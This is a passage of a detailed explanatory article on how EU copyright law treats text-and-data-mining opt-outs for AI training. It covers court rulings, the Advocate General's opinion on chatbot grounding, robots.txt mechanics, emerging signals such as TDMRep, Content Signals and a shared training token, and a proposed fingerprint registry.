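The Munich ruling and Szpunar's opinion can be at least partly reconciled, because a court could hold both that Article 4 covers training in general and that a model which can recite a protected text contains an infringing copy. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* rejects the second point. It treats memorisation as an unintended error in the later use of the model, and argues that it may count as incidental inclusion and should not affect the legality of training.

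Under the Munich approach, rightholders can win without opting out, because no exception covers the memorised copy. But they need near-verbatim output as evidence, which is easier to get for a hit song whose lyrics appear on many websites than for a museum's catalogue entry that appears on one. Statistical offices would gain almost nothing, because copyright does not protect their figures. The judgment is also a first-instance decision, so other courts need not follow it.

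### Answers built from live pages

The main part of Szpunar's opinion concerns grounding, in which a chatbot retrieves web pages to answer a question. He regards this as an online use of press publications. According to the CJEU, he sees two ways it can infringe the publisher's right. The chatbot may have got past an effective technical barrier, such as a paywall, or its answer may reuse the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts in the article.

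The provider is liable if such use is inherent in its business model or if it has failed to take adequate measures against that use. Google had argued that publishers who leave their articles open to all implicitly agree to this use. Szpunar disagreed because Google uses the same bots for its search index and its chatbot, so blocking them may affect how a publisher's site appears in search results.

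Schrepel thinks this observation undermines another part of the opinion, where Szpunar says publishers have a strong bargaining position because chatbots need their news. A publisher that blocks the bots risks losing the search engine that brings most of its readers, while a chatbot that loses one publisher can use another. The trade-off is even worse for a public body such as a health ministry, which wants people to find its advice through search and has no commercial reason to risk that for a licence fee.

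Most public datasets would not benefit from this part of the opinion, because only publishers of journalism hold the press publishers' right.

### What makes a reservation valid

National courts have disagreed about how much a machine must be able to do with the text of a reservation.

| Ruling | How the holder had objected | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| *DPG Media v HowardsHome*, Amsterdam District Court, 2024 | robots.txt rules for a few named AI crawlers | No |
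| *Kneschke v LAION*, Hamburg Regional Court, 2024 | Plain-language terms on a photo platform | Probably, but the court did not need to decide |
| *BoligPortal v ReData*, Danish Maritime and Commercial Court, 2025 | Plain-language policy on the website | Yes |
| *Kneschke v LAION*, Hamburg Higher Regional Court, 2025 | The same photo platform's terms | No, for copies made in 2021 |

HowardsHome, a Dutch media-monitoring company, scraped news sites to alert its clients to relevant articles. DPG Media and other publishers argued that they had reserved their rights. According to Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), the Amsterdam court held that Article 4(3) does not prescribe a particular technical standard, but that automated systems must be able to detect and process the reservation in practice. The publishers had refused access to crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot but not to HowardsHome's.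 A data holder that excludes only specific AI companies may therefore not have reserved its rights against others.

The Danish court was far more lenient about the form of a reservation. ReData scraped data from BoligPortal, a rental housing website, although a policy on the site prohibited this. The court accepted the policy as an appropriate reservation. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *EU copyright law roundup* reports that a clear and accessible policy in ordinary HTML was enough, without anything in robots.txt.

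Small data holders might like this approach, since anyone can write a sentence on a web page. But nearly every web page is HTML, so if HTML counts as machine-readable, the requirement excludes almost nothing online, and a crawler operator would have to find and understand the relevant page on every site, in every language. Open Future criticises the court for effectively treating anything publicly accessible online as machine-readable. Its analysis is by Paul Keller, who co-edits a draft vocabulary for opt-out signals and has long argued for standardised ones, but the objection does not depend on his involvement in that work.

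### Kneschke v LAION

The Hamburg litigation gives the fullest account of what a machine must be able to do. LAION, a German non-profit association, built LAION-5B, a public dataset of billions of image links and descriptions that developers use to train image generators. To check whether each description matched its picture, LAION downloaded the pictures and ran them through an existing AI model. One was a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a photo agency's website, whose terms prohibited automated access.

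In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court rejected Kneschke's claim because the research exception applied, so it did not need to decide whether the terms were a valid reservation. It suggested that they probably were, because large language models can understand ordinary prose. The court thought it would be inconsistent to let developers build powerful language models under the exception without requiring them to use such models to read an objection.

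The Hamburg Higher Regional Court, which ruled on the appeal in December 2025, disagreed about the terms. It held that a reservation is machine-readable only if software can interpret it well enough to exclude the reserved content automatically. Being able to capture the text is not enough. Lawyers call a reservation that meets this requirement machine-actionable.

The judges took the idea largely from the explanatory memorandum to the German copyright law, whose drafters wanted mining to remain automated. Open Future finds no equivalent explanation in the directive's recitals but thinks the reading fits the directive's purpose. Recital 18 creates some difficulty because it lists a website's terms and conditions among the machine-readable means. One can reconcile the reading with the recital by accepting terms and conditions only when software can act on them.

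Another problem was that the agency's terms did not mention text and data mining, so a program would have had to work out that a general ban on automated access included it. A rights holder can avoid this problem by naming the use it wants to reserve.

### The technology of 2021

The Higher Regional Court applied its test to the technology available when LAION made the copies, in the second half of 2021. Kneschke had to show that software of that time could interpret the terms, and according to Hannes Snellman he failed. Language models that can easily read such clauses were not yet widely available. Open Future doubts that a court would decide the same way about copies made in 2025.

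So the same opt-out sentence on a website could be invalid for a copy made in 2021 and valid for one made in 2026. This seems fair to developers, who could not have used tools that did not yet exist. It is awkward for rightholders, because they may have to prove years later what crawlers could understand when the copy was made, and they seldom know when that was.

Courts will also have to decide which technology must be able to read a reservation. A current language model can interpret almost any terms page, but an ordinary crawler fetches millions of pages and typically does not use a language model to read each site's terms. Plain-language reservations are probably valid today if the test is what the best available software could do, but most of them still fail if the test is what crawlers normally do.

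According to KIberblick, Szpunar would accept a reservation in terms of use if current crawlers can reliably understand it. This suggests a standard based on ordinary practice, although the word "can" allows other readings. The AI Act supports a standard beyond ordinary practice, since it requires providers to identify reservations with "state-of-the-art technologies".

Szpunar is much clearer about robots.txt, which he accepts as a usual means of reserving rights. He also accepts Google-Extended, a name that site owners can list in that file to keep their content out of Gemini's training. The option with the least legal risk is to use such a signal and add an express written statement about TDM. The signal alone is imprecise. If a holder relies only on the statement, the outcome depends on how a court describes the crawlers in use at the time.

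### The research route

Both Hamburg courts held that LAION could rely on the exception for scientific research, which applies regardless of any opt-out, so even a flawless reservation would not have helped Kneschke. The Regional Court reasoned that building a dataset can be research if it serves later discoveries, even if it produces no new knowledge immediately. LAION had published the dataset free of charge, and the fact that commercial companies also use it did not change the result. Kneschke had not shown that any company controlled LAION and had preferential access to its results.

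A non-profit body can therefore assemble a dataset from reserved works, and companies can then train on what it publishes. Rightholders understandably see this as a gap in the opt-out, though the gap is narrower in LAION's case because the dataset contains links to the pictures rather than copies of them. A company that downloads the pictures makes its own copies and needs its own legal basis. For commercial training, that basis is Article 4, and the company must check again for reservations.

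The appeal court did not decide whether training itself is text and data mining. It limited its reasoning to the steps before training, as Hannes Snellman stresses, and left that question to the CJEU. Germany's Federal Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on the case.

### How national laws word the reservation

Some of the disagreement between courts may arise because member states did not all use the same wording when they wrote Article 4 into their own laws.

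The Dutch copyright act stays close to the directive, requiring an express reservation in an appropriate manner and giving machine-readable means as an example. A Dutch court could in principle accept another appropriate form, though the Amsterdam ruling suggests that it would want software to be able to process the reservation.

German law is stricter. Under section 44b(3) of the copyright act, a reservation for works accessible online is effective only if it is in machine-readable form, which the directive gives only as an example. The Danish court asked only whether a policy was clear and accessible, but a German court would probably also have to find that it was machine-readable.

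For works available online, Poland's copyright act requires the reservation to be in a machine-readable format, as defined in the national act on open data and the re-use of public sector information, together with metadata. That definition comes from the Open Data Directive and describes a file format structured so that software can easily identify, recognise and extract specific data. Legislators wrote it to make government data easier to re-use, but in Poland it now also helps determine whether a rightholder has reserved their rights. A paragraph in a website's terms does not fit the definition well. A robots.txt file fits better, but it is less clear what metadata the law expects with it.

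The Polish government also considered excluding generative models from the exception altogether. It put this into an early draft and later dropped it.

National courts must interpret these laws in line with the directive, so the differences could shrink once the CJEU explains what "machine-readable" means. None of the four questions in *Like Company* directly concerns that term. Until the Court gets such a question, a rights holder whose website attracts crawlers from several countries would be wise to satisfy the strictest national wording.

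### Who may reserve

Only rightholders can reserve their rights, but other people often control a website's robots.txt file. Lawenda (2026) notes in *Who sets the consent signal?* that site owners frequently do not hold the rights in the content they publish, and that platforms and hosting companies write many of the opt-outs.

The Hamburg Regional Court was ready to let Kneschke rely on terms that the photo agency had written. This is sensible where an agency markets pictures on the photographer's behalf, because photographers would otherwise find it hard to reserve their rights on a site they do not run. Express authorisation to reserve rights on the rightholder's behalf would be safer. A museum could ask for it when acquiring prints, and a data portal could include it in the terms under which government agencies upload their datasets.

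A reservation made without the rightholder's authority is of doubtful validity. For example, a library might host a digitised novel by a living author and block AI crawlers from its whole site to protect its servers. If the library owns no rights in the novel and the author has said nothing, then on a literal reading nobody has reserved the use, and a developer with lawful access may copy the book for mining. But the developer cannot tell from the site's robots.txt file who owns the rights in each work. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice promise to obey the file whoever wrote it, so the library's block may stop them from copying the novel even if the law allows it.

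The author has the opposite problem if she objects to training and the library does not, because she cannot edit the library's robots.txt. She could publish a reservation on her own website, and she might argue that it covers every copy because the directive refers to the use of works, not web addresses. The Hamburg test makes that argument difficult, since a crawler that visits the library cannot automatically connect the book with a statement on another site. She would do better to ask the library to add a signal, or to put one in the file herself.

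In a volunteer project, each contributor may own the copyright in their text or photographs, while the organisation behind the project may hold the database right in the collection. The organisation can reserve the database right in its own name, but it needs authority from contributors before it can safely claim to reserve their copyright.

### Training outside the EU

In *Like Company*, Google also argued that Hungarian law did not apply because it had not used any hardware in Hungary to train the chatbot, according to the CJEU's summary. Copyright law is national, so a court normally asks where someone made the copy. If a crawler in Texas downloads a Slovenian archive's pictures onto a server in Texas, American law would normally decide whether the copying was lawful. Verfassungsblog (2025) notes that two lower US courts have found that fair use can cover training. An American court would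 have no reason to apply Article 4(3) as such, even if the archive had clearly reserved its rights.

Szpunar considered whether EU law can protect works against training carried out outside the EU, but he regarded the question as hypothetical because the Court can decide the case without answering it. He was more definite about the chatbot's answers. He concluded that EU law may regulate them without breaching the territorial principle, because users in the EU receive them regardless of where Google trained the model.

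Legislators meant the AI Act's duty to respect reservations to cover models trained abroad, but they said so only in a recital, which can guide the interpretation of an article but cannot create an obligation by itself. The Commission, as regulator, can fine a provider that breaches the duty, but the archive would not receive damages.

The Munich ruling on song lyrics may help rightholders when a model was trained entirely outside the EU. If a model contains copies of the texts it has memorised, a company that installs it on a server in Frankfurt makes new copies in Germany, and German copyright law could apply to them. The archive would still have to show that the model had memorised its material, and it probably could not do so for a collection of pictures or tables that a crawler fetched only once.

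## What the technical signals can and cannot express

Courts have mostly asked for a reservation that software can act on, and nearly every crawler already reads robots.txt, a file website owners have used since 1994 to keep crawlers away from parts of their servers. It covers who may fetch a page, whereas a reservation under Article 4(3) concerns what people do with the page afterwards. Several newer signals are meant to cover that later use, and on 30 October 2026 four of the largest AI companies backed one of them.

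### How a crawler reads robots.txt

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published the current rules for robots.txt in 2022 as RFC 9309. A crawler that follows them goes through five steps.

1. Before it fetches any page, it requests robots.txt from the root of the website. Every subdomain needs its own file, so rules on a ministry's main site do not cover a separate subdomain for data.
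2. If there is no such file, the crawler may fetch everything. If the server breaks down and returns an error, the crawler has to assume that it may fetch nothing.
3. It looks for a group of rules under its own name, such as GPTBot for OpenAI's training crawler. If it finds none, it uses the group marked with an asterisk, which is for everyone else.
4. It compares the page's path with the Allow and Disallow lines in that group. The longest match wins, so a site can disallow everything and still allow one folder.
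5. It fetches the page or moves on to the next one.

The third step can surprise site owners because a crawler with its own group ignores the asterisk group. Suppose a museum uses the asterisk group to keep all crawlers out of a folder of unfinished catalogue entries. If it later adds a group for GPTBot that blocks only the photo archive, GPTBot can then crawl the unfinished entries.

These rules don't specify a purpose. Owners get around this by naming crawlers, which works if a company runs a different crawler for each purpose. OpenAI does, so a site can block GPTBot and still appear in ChatGPT's search results, as the blog No Hacks explains. Google-Extended, by contrast, is only a name in the file, with no crawler of its own. Googlebot fetches the page for search, and Google then checks for that name before it uses the content for Gemini.

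Owners also have to know every crawler's name. Existing lists will not include a company that starts crawling next month, and under the Amsterdam ruling a list of names may not reserve rights against the companies it leaves out. An owner could instead block all crawlers except a few named search engines, but that would also shut out small search engines and university projects.

### Signals that name a use

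Publishers and technologists in a community group of the web standards body W3C developed the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) specifically for Article 4. Its main value is 1 if the rightholder reserves text and data mining and 0 if not. The rightholder can put this value in a file at a fixed address on the site, in the page's code, or in the HTTP header, which is information that a server sends with each page or file. An optional second value links to a policy, where the rightholder can name a contact for licences and treat research differently from other purposes.

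TDMRep follows the directive closely, so there is little doubt about what a value of 1 means in law. But the legal definition of mining is very broad, so the reservation also covers a small company that only wants to count place names in old newspapers.

In 2025, Cloudflare, which provides security and delivery services to a large share of websites, introduced Content Signals, a line in robots.txt with up to three settings: `search`, `ai-input` (which includes grounding in live pages) and `ai-train`. A site owner who wants to allow search engines but refuse training would write `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no`. According to Cloudflare, omitting a setting expresses no preference, so this owner has taken no position on grounding. The standard text that accompanies the line describes any restriction as an express reservation under Article 4, which should help the owner in court.

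Really Simple Licensing (RSL), also from 2025, adds a line to robots.txt that links to a separate licence file. In that file, the owner can permit some uses and prohibit others, distinguish commercial from non-commercial or educational users, and ask for a fee, attribution or a voluntary contribution. A voluntary contribution might suit an open-data project that needs help with its server bills. RSL can express more than the other web signals, but a developer's software has to interpret all of it. A developer that would rather not pay can rely on the copyright exception unless the file also amounts to a valid reservation.

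More proposals keep arriving. Cardillo (2026), in *AI.TXT*, suggests another file at a fixed address, with fields for training, licensing terms and attribution.

All of these depend on crawler operators writing new software. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, notes that Google's robots.txt parser drops lines it does not recognise, so they have no effect there, however clear they are to a human reader. Vaughan (2026), in *Defining Machine Readability for Usage Preferences and Policy Expression*, separates several properties that people tend to lump together: software must be able to find a signal, parse it, interpret it and act on it, and somebody must be able to verify it. The Hamburg appeal court demanded something close to the fourth property, that software can act on the signal. Vaughan works for the foundation behind Common Crawl, a non-profit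 archive of web pages from which developers build many training datasets.

### The IETF vocabulary

Publishers and AI companies could avoid much of this confusion if they agreed on what words like "training" and "search" mean. The IETF started a working group called AI Preferences nearly two years ago to agree on these definitions, prompted in part by work on the EU's code of practice (Cooper, 2026, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*). The group has two main drafts, one that defines the vocabulary and one that specifies how to attach preferences to web content.

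The September 2026 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines three categories. AI training is "using an asset to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model". AI use means feeding a generative model material that the user has not supplied directly, as in grounding. Search means selecting material and directing people to it, with a link to the original and excerpts only to help them judge its relevance. Summaries do not count as search.

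An owner can allow or disallow each category. If the owner does neither, the preference is "unknown", and Keller and Thomson take no position on what a developer should then do. Under EU law, however, the exception applies unless the owner has reserved their rights, so "unknown" works much like permission.

The training category is narrower than text and data mining in EU law, because it leaves out models trained exclusively for tasks such as classification or ranking. A weather service that disallowed AI training would not be objecting to a company that trained a classifier to sort the service's storm reports. This probably suits many open-data publishers, who object to chatbots but not to statistics. Using the narrower category assumes that a rightholder may reserve only part of what Article 4 covers. No court has directly decided that question, but Advocate General Szpunar's acceptance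 of Google-Extended, which concerns only Gemini, suggests that this is allowed.

Search also takes priority over the other two categories. If a site allows search but disallows training, a search engine may still train models on its pages, provided it uses those models and their output only for search as the draft defines it.

When stated preferences conflict, the most restrictive one applies. But a separate agreement that explicitly permits a use will probably override the preference, unless the agreement provides otherwise. CC BY looks like such an agreement, so a "no training" preference on a CC BY dataset may have as little effect under the technical rules as it has under the licence.

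Small typing errors can also make a preference unknown under the draft. In Keller and Thomson's format, an owner refuses training by writing `train-ai=n`. If the owner puts the `n` in quotation marks, that preference becomes unknown. A capital letter in a category's name makes the whole statement unreadable, so every preference in it becomes unknown.

*AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) describes two places to put these preferences, an HTTP header called Content-Usage and a line of the same name in robots.txt. The header is useful for data portals because a server can send it with a spreadsheet or a PDF, which can't contain an HTML tag.

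Keller and Thomson warn that their text does not reflect a consensus of the working group. Cooper reports that the group is close to agreement on training and has mostly agreed on search, after a more heated discussion, but still disagrees about AI use. Open questions include whether a user who gives a chatbot a link to a report has "directly" provided the report, and whether a developer that distributes a model must pass on the preferences attached to its training material. Keller and Thomson also state that a preference is not a security mechanism and that recipients choose whether to follow it.

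### The shared training token

Content-Usage has the same drawback as Content Signals, since existing parsers do not recognise the line. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, proposed a way around this on 30 October 2026. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, keeps the grammar of robots.txt unchanged and adds only a name, which he calls a policy token. The owner writes it where the name of a crawler would normally go:

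```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This refuses AI training for the whole site except the press kit. Older software treats the token as the name of another crawler and skips the group of rules, so adding it breaks nothing. The working group's vocabulary defines "AI training".

Sasson points out that the asterisk group in robots.txt never applies to the token, and that a file without the token expresses no preference about training. A site that already lists crawlers by name therefore has to add a group for the token as well. A crawler that respects the token may still fetch every page, so the token does not help a portal whose main problem is an overloaded server.

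On the day Kelley submitted the draft, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour the token. Their plans differ in scope and timing.

| Company | What a refusal will cover | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Training only, with a separate setting for grounding | 1 February 2027 |
| Google | Training of Gemini and grounding in some Gemini products, unless the site has its own Google-Extended rule | Early 2027 |
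| OpenAI | Training of its foundational generative models | "In the coming months" |
| Anthropic | No details yet | No date, but work has begun |

Reports of the timetable vary, partly because the companies made different kinds of statements. Google's blog post, quoted at length in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026), gives only the year 2027. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) cites a more precise date, "early 2027", from Google's crawler documentation. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* does not give a month.

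Sasson reports that Anthropic had announced nothing by 30 October. Rijo quotes Kelley telling the working group's mailing list that the company had already started implementing support. Both reports can be right, since Kelley's message was not a company announcement. Cooper writes that all four have committed to supporting the token by 2027, which goes further than OpenAI and Anthropic have said.

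Google plans to treat the token as if the site had disallowed Google-Extended. That would block both training and grounding in the Gemini app and on Vertex AI, its platform for business customers, although many site owners would like to control the two separately. A health agency that used the token to refuse training would also disappear as a source for answers in the Gemini app. It could explicitly allow Google-Extended to become a source again, but Sasson finds no way in Google's documentation to allow grounding while refusing training. The AI features in Google's ordinary search have a separate control, in a tool for site owners, which Google says does not affect training.

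Microsoft lets a site refuse training but stay available for answers in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. A site can also allow grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in the grounding service that Microsoft sells to other businesses, and it can set preferences page by page.

Microsoft currently accepts two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as restrictions on training or grounding. According to Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, sites that use these tags must set the new preferences by 1 March 2027 to keep their restrictions, and a temporary grounding control will be available from 15 December 2026 to 30 September 2027. Sasson adds that once Microsoft detects one of the new preferences anywhere on a site, it disregards the old tags on every page. A library that converted its home page first would lose the old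 protection on the rest of its catalogue.

OpenAI will keep its existing crawler controls alongside the token. It has not explained how it will treat a site that allows GPTBot but refuses training through the token, so it is safer for site owners to keep the two consistent.

Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, objects that publishers still depend on the companies to honour the token. Other developers have not promised to do so, though OpenAI encourages them to join. The objection has less force in the EU than elsewhere, because if the token counts as a valid reservation, providers of general-purpose models are legally required to comply with it, even if they call their participation voluntary. Google already describes the proposal as consistent with the EU's code of practice, so it would be awkward for the company to argue later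 that the token is not a proper opt-out.

Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, also worries that the companies' support could make Kelley's draft the usual way to refuse training, whatever the IETF working group decides. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and the group has not yet discussed whether to adopt this one. She also finds it notable that the token has no counterpart for search, although Google and Microsoft together have almost the entire web search market and could have let sites declare "search yes, training no" in a single standard form. Her final concern is that the companies have settled on a signal for training just as the industry has turned its attention to what models do with live content.

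The last point may be the main issue for a news site whose readers now get their answers from a chatbot, but it matters less to a rights holder that objects specifically to training.

### One file for an open-data portal

Suppose that a non-profit association runs a portal with air-quality readings, maps and written guides. It is not a public body, and it owns the copyright in the guides and the database right in the collection. It has not put them under an open licence. It wants people to find the portal through search engines and welcomes researchers, but it does not want companies to train commercial models on the material. Its robots.txt might look like this:

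```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Content-Usage: search=y, train-ai=n

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The file has no group for Googlebot, so Googlebot follows the first group and may fetch everything. The portal stays in Google Search. Because the second group disallows Google-Extended, Google should keep the content out of Gemini's training. It should also keep the content out of the Gemini app's answers, although the association never asked for that. The token will add nothing at Google, since the file already has a rule for Google-Extended.

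GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot may not fetch anything. OpenAI's search crawler and Microsoft's Bingbot fall under the first group and may fetch everything. From February 2027, Microsoft will also apply the token. The grounding setting allows grounding by default, so Copilot could still use the air-quality guides in an answer even though Microsoft would keep them out of training.

A crawler run by a start-up unknown to the association also belongs to the first group. The Allow line lets it in, and its operator can learn of the association's objection only from the general statements about training. If the crawler's software recognises none of these statements, it will collect the whole portal. A court could still regard the token or the Content-Signal line as a reservation against this company, because both refer to a use rather than to a list of competitors. The association would then have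 to show that software available at the time could act on them.

The file allows a university's crawler to access the guides, but `ai-train=no` and `train-ai=n` do not distinguish between a university and a company. A research group that follows the file will therefore not train a generative model on the guides, even if it qualifies as a research organisation in the EU and Article 3 allows it to do so. An independent researcher, or a university outside the EU, has no such assurance.

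| Signal | Search allowed | Research allowed | Commercial training refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler names in robots.txt | Yes | Only for research crawlers that the portal can name | Only for companies that it can name |
| TDMRep | No separate setting | Yes, in the linked policy | Yes |
| Content Signals | Yes | No | Yes, but research training too |
| RSL | Yes | Yes, through categories of users | Yes |
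| IETF vocabulary | Yes | No | Generative training only, including research |
| Shared token | No | No | Generative training only, including research |

Only the more elaborate signals can express the association's whole wish. The signal that the four large companies back can express only a third of it, and only roughly. The association could partly make up for this by publishing a plain permission for all non-commercial research, linking to it from a TDMRep policy, and offering researchers a bulk download so that they do not need to crawl.

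It also has to decide whether to allow CCBot, the crawler that builds the Common Crawl web archive. Researchers rely on the archive because few of them can afford to crawl the web themselves, but commercial developers also take training data from it. The file above allows CCBot, which helps researchers but gives companies another way to get the content. Disallowing CCBot would stop both groups from getting the content through future crawls. A robots.txt file cannot allow an archive to copy pages on the condition that it shares them only with researchers.

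If the portal also hosted official price statistics under CC BY, the association would have to exempt the folder containing them. It could do so with an Allow line in the token's group, as with the press kit in Kelley's example, but it would also need to change the site-wide statements in the first group. Otherwise those statements would still opt the statistics out of training, and under the vocabulary's rule the more restrictive statement would apply.

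### What happens when somebody copies the dataset

The rules in the portal's robots.txt file are location-based, meaning that each applies to a web address. If a volunteer copies the air-quality guides to another site, a crawler there reads that site's robots.txt and would not normally check the portal's. A work-based signal is attached to the document file or its contents, so it may survive copying.

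This problem especially affects open data because its publishers want people to copy it. A newspaper can ask a mirror site to take down its articles, but a publisher that has released its data under CC BY has already given permission for mirrors. The licence requires whoever runs a mirror to keep the copyright and licence notices, but it does not require them to reproduce the original site's robots.txt.

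The simplest work-based signal is metadata inside the file. Photographers can use a field in the industry's standard metadata format to record whether they object to data mining, and TDMRep has equivalents for PDFs and e-books. The metadata stays with the file as long as people copy the file unchanged. It is lost if a website removes it when resizing pictures, or if a developer extracts only the text from a PDF.

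Datasets often lack even this. An ordinary CSV file, the plain-text format of many government tables, has no field for rights. A publisher can add a readme file to the download, but the next person to upload the table may leave it out.

A fingerprint identifies content without attaching anything to it. The best-known candidate is the International Standard Content Code (ISCC). Software calculates the code from the content, so anyone who has the file can recalculate it. Changing a single character produces a completely different ordinary checksum, but ISCC is designed to give similar files similar codes, so software can recognise a picture after someone has renamed it or saved it in another format.

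The code contains no objection, however. Somebody has to keep a register that links it to one, and developers have to look it up.

| Signal | After an exact copy to another site | After conversion or partial copying |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt rules, including the token | Lost | Lost |
| HTTP header | Lost, unless the new host sends the same one | Lost |
| Tag in a web page's code | Kept if the whole page moves | Lost when someone extracts the text |
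| Metadata inside the file | Kept | Often lost |
| Fingerprint in a register | Still matches | Matches if the new version is similar enough |

Fingerprints are likely to work better for pictures, recordings and articles than for tables of data. A statistical office that revises its figures every month would have to register every release. A company that takes 500 rows from one table and merges them with three other sources may end up with a file that bears little resemblance to the original. The developer also has to calculate fingerprints before its cleaning process changes the content too much.

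### The proposed EU registry

In July 2026 the Commission published a feasibility study on such a register. The researchers combined desk research with interviews, a survey and a workshop, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*. They found that today's opt-out mechanisms are fragmented, unevenly implemented and often not effective enough, and that developers meet contradictory signals when they process the web automatically. The study concludes that an EU register using fingerprints could be useful, particularly where metadata is missing or unreliable.

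*EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 2026) reports that the study recommends starting with a pilot. A central search tool would connect to industry or national bodies, which would handle the registrations. For example, a photographer might register with a collecting society, and a developer could check its files against all the participating bodies in one search.

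The registry would not store the works, run a market for licences or decide who owns what. Thousands of websites carry the same statutes, census tables and digitised paintings, and a publisher might register some of them as its own. A developer who found a match could not tell from the registry whether the registrant had any rights to reserve. A cautious developer would drop the material, so a mistaken claim could keep a public domain text out of training data.

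Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* acknowledges that scholars and rightholders worry about linking copyright to any registry, but finds that fingerprints have undeniable advantages over traditional metadata when developers process material on a global scale. STM, an association of academic publishers, accepts in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that the registry would help AI companies find reservations, but objects that it would be expensive to build and maintain and would not settle how far those companies comply.

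STM is right that finding an objection and obeying it are separate problems, but a registry would still weaken one excuse. A developer that trained on a mirrored copy can currently say that nothing on the mirror indicated a reservation. That excuse would be harder to make if a routine search of the registry would have found one.

Opting out also places a burden on rightholders. According to Pinsent Masons, the UK government considered a "do not train" registry in its 2024 consultation, and respondents thought it would be impossible for individuals and small businesses to opt out across many platforms and copies. The government has since shelved its plan for an exception with an opt-out. Fingerprints would reduce this work, because one registration would cover every sufficiently similar copy. But someone would still have to register each work, and a local archive with 80,000 scanned photographs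 would need software and staff to do it.

The Commission has not committed to building a registry. *New study on the establishment of an EU-level text and data mining*, a notice from the Greek copyright office (OPI), reports that the Commission will consider next steps and that a registry would complement existing solutions, not replace them.

### Which protocols will count in the EU

A developer would need a great deal of software to support every signal described here, and a data holder would have to do a lot of work to use them all. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers a way to narrow the choice. Under Measure 1.3 of its copyright chapter, signatories promise to respect robots.txt and other suitable protocols, and the Commission is trying to establish which other protocols are suitable.

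The European Commission opened a consultation on 11 December 2025, according to *European Commission launches consultation on AI Act opt-out protocols* (2025) by CEPIC, which represents picture agencies. The goal, according to CEPIC, is a list of protocols that model providers should respect when they crawl the web for training data. The Commission asked rightholders, AI providers, civil society groups and standards bodies how feasible and how widely used the different solutions were, starting with those described in the EUIPO's study. The law firm CMS gives the deadline as 23 January 2026.

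A workshop followed on 2 June 2026, and the Commission published a summary within about a week (CEPIC, *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop*, 2026). In late July, the Commission said in a reply to the European Parliament that the process was still under way (European Commission, 2026). It does not appear to have published a list since.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, argues on its blog, Project DisCo, that mandating ineffective opt-out mechanisms would make AI innovation harder and more expensive. It objects most to metadata inside files, because people can alter it, websites routinely strip it, and it cannot reliably show who owns a work. The CCIA wants the Commission to leave the choice of mechanisms to consensus-based bodies such as the IETF.

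The criticism of metadata is partly fair, because nobody checks whether the person who wrote "no data mining" into a picture's metadata had the right to do so. Robots.txt has the same problem, yet the companies accept it, even though it often comes from a site owner with no rights in the content. Metadata also often goes missing, but that is a weak reason to ignore it when it is there. Developers could read it before their own cleaning process removes it.

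Rightholders whose work appears mainly on other people's websites have good reason to want other signals besides robots.txt. If the list contained only location-based signals, a photographer who had licensed one picture to a hundred newspapers would have to persuade each of them to reserve her rights.

The IETF working group has spent nearly two years on its vocabulary and still has no consensus on an important part of it, which is a reason not to leave the matter to the IETF. The companies did not wait for the group in October, when they backed a draft it had not discussed. Their haste at least shows that they can agree on a signal quickly when they want to, and the token is simple enough that the Commission could hardly dismiss it as impractical.

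However, the token might not qualify yet. According to Knowledgespeak, under the code a protocol should be state of the art, possible for developers to implement, and already used by many rightholders in the cultural and creative industries. Website owners have little reason to adopt a signal before crawlers respond to it, and few developers would benefit from supporting one that is rarely used. The four companies' promises may give owners a reason to adopt the token, but the companies have made no comparable commitment to TDMRep or RSL.

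Adding a protocol to the list would also matter for providers that have not signed the code. The Commission told Parliament that its AI Office supervises all providers of general-purpose models, including non-signatories, and a provider would find it hard to argue that state-of-the-art technology could not detect a protocol on an official list. A signal missing from the list might still reserve rights under Article 4, because the list would serve the AI Act and only courts can decide whether such a signal is valid under Article 4.

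The code's criterion also measures adoption among cultural and creative businesses, which mostly want to refuse training or charge for it. An environmental agency or a volunteer mapping project may need a protocol for allowing researchers to use its data while asking companies for attribution, but its needs have little influence on the Commission's assessment of how widely rightholders use each signal.

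## How many websites opt out and who makes the choice

The Commission wants to recognise protocols that many rightholders already use, but very few ordinary European websites use any protocol. In October 2026 Lawenda crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists taken from Common Crawl. Of the 3,445,751 sites that responded, 45,837 (about 1.3%) opted out of AI training. The share ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

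Other researchers report rates of 10%, 25% or 60%, mostly because they looked at more popular sites or at newspapers. Even the low European figures overstate how many owners have made a decision, because shop platforms and hosting companies wrote many of the opt-outs for their customers.

### What counted as an opt-out

For each domain, Lawenda collected robots.txt, the headers and code of the home page, the TDMRep file and two newer text files, llms.txt and ai.txt. A site counted as opting out if it did any of the following:

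- reserved its rights through TDMRep
- blocked a named generative AI crawler from the whole site
- used the Content Signals setting `ai-train=no` or a "noai" tag
- objected to AI training in plain language in one of the text files

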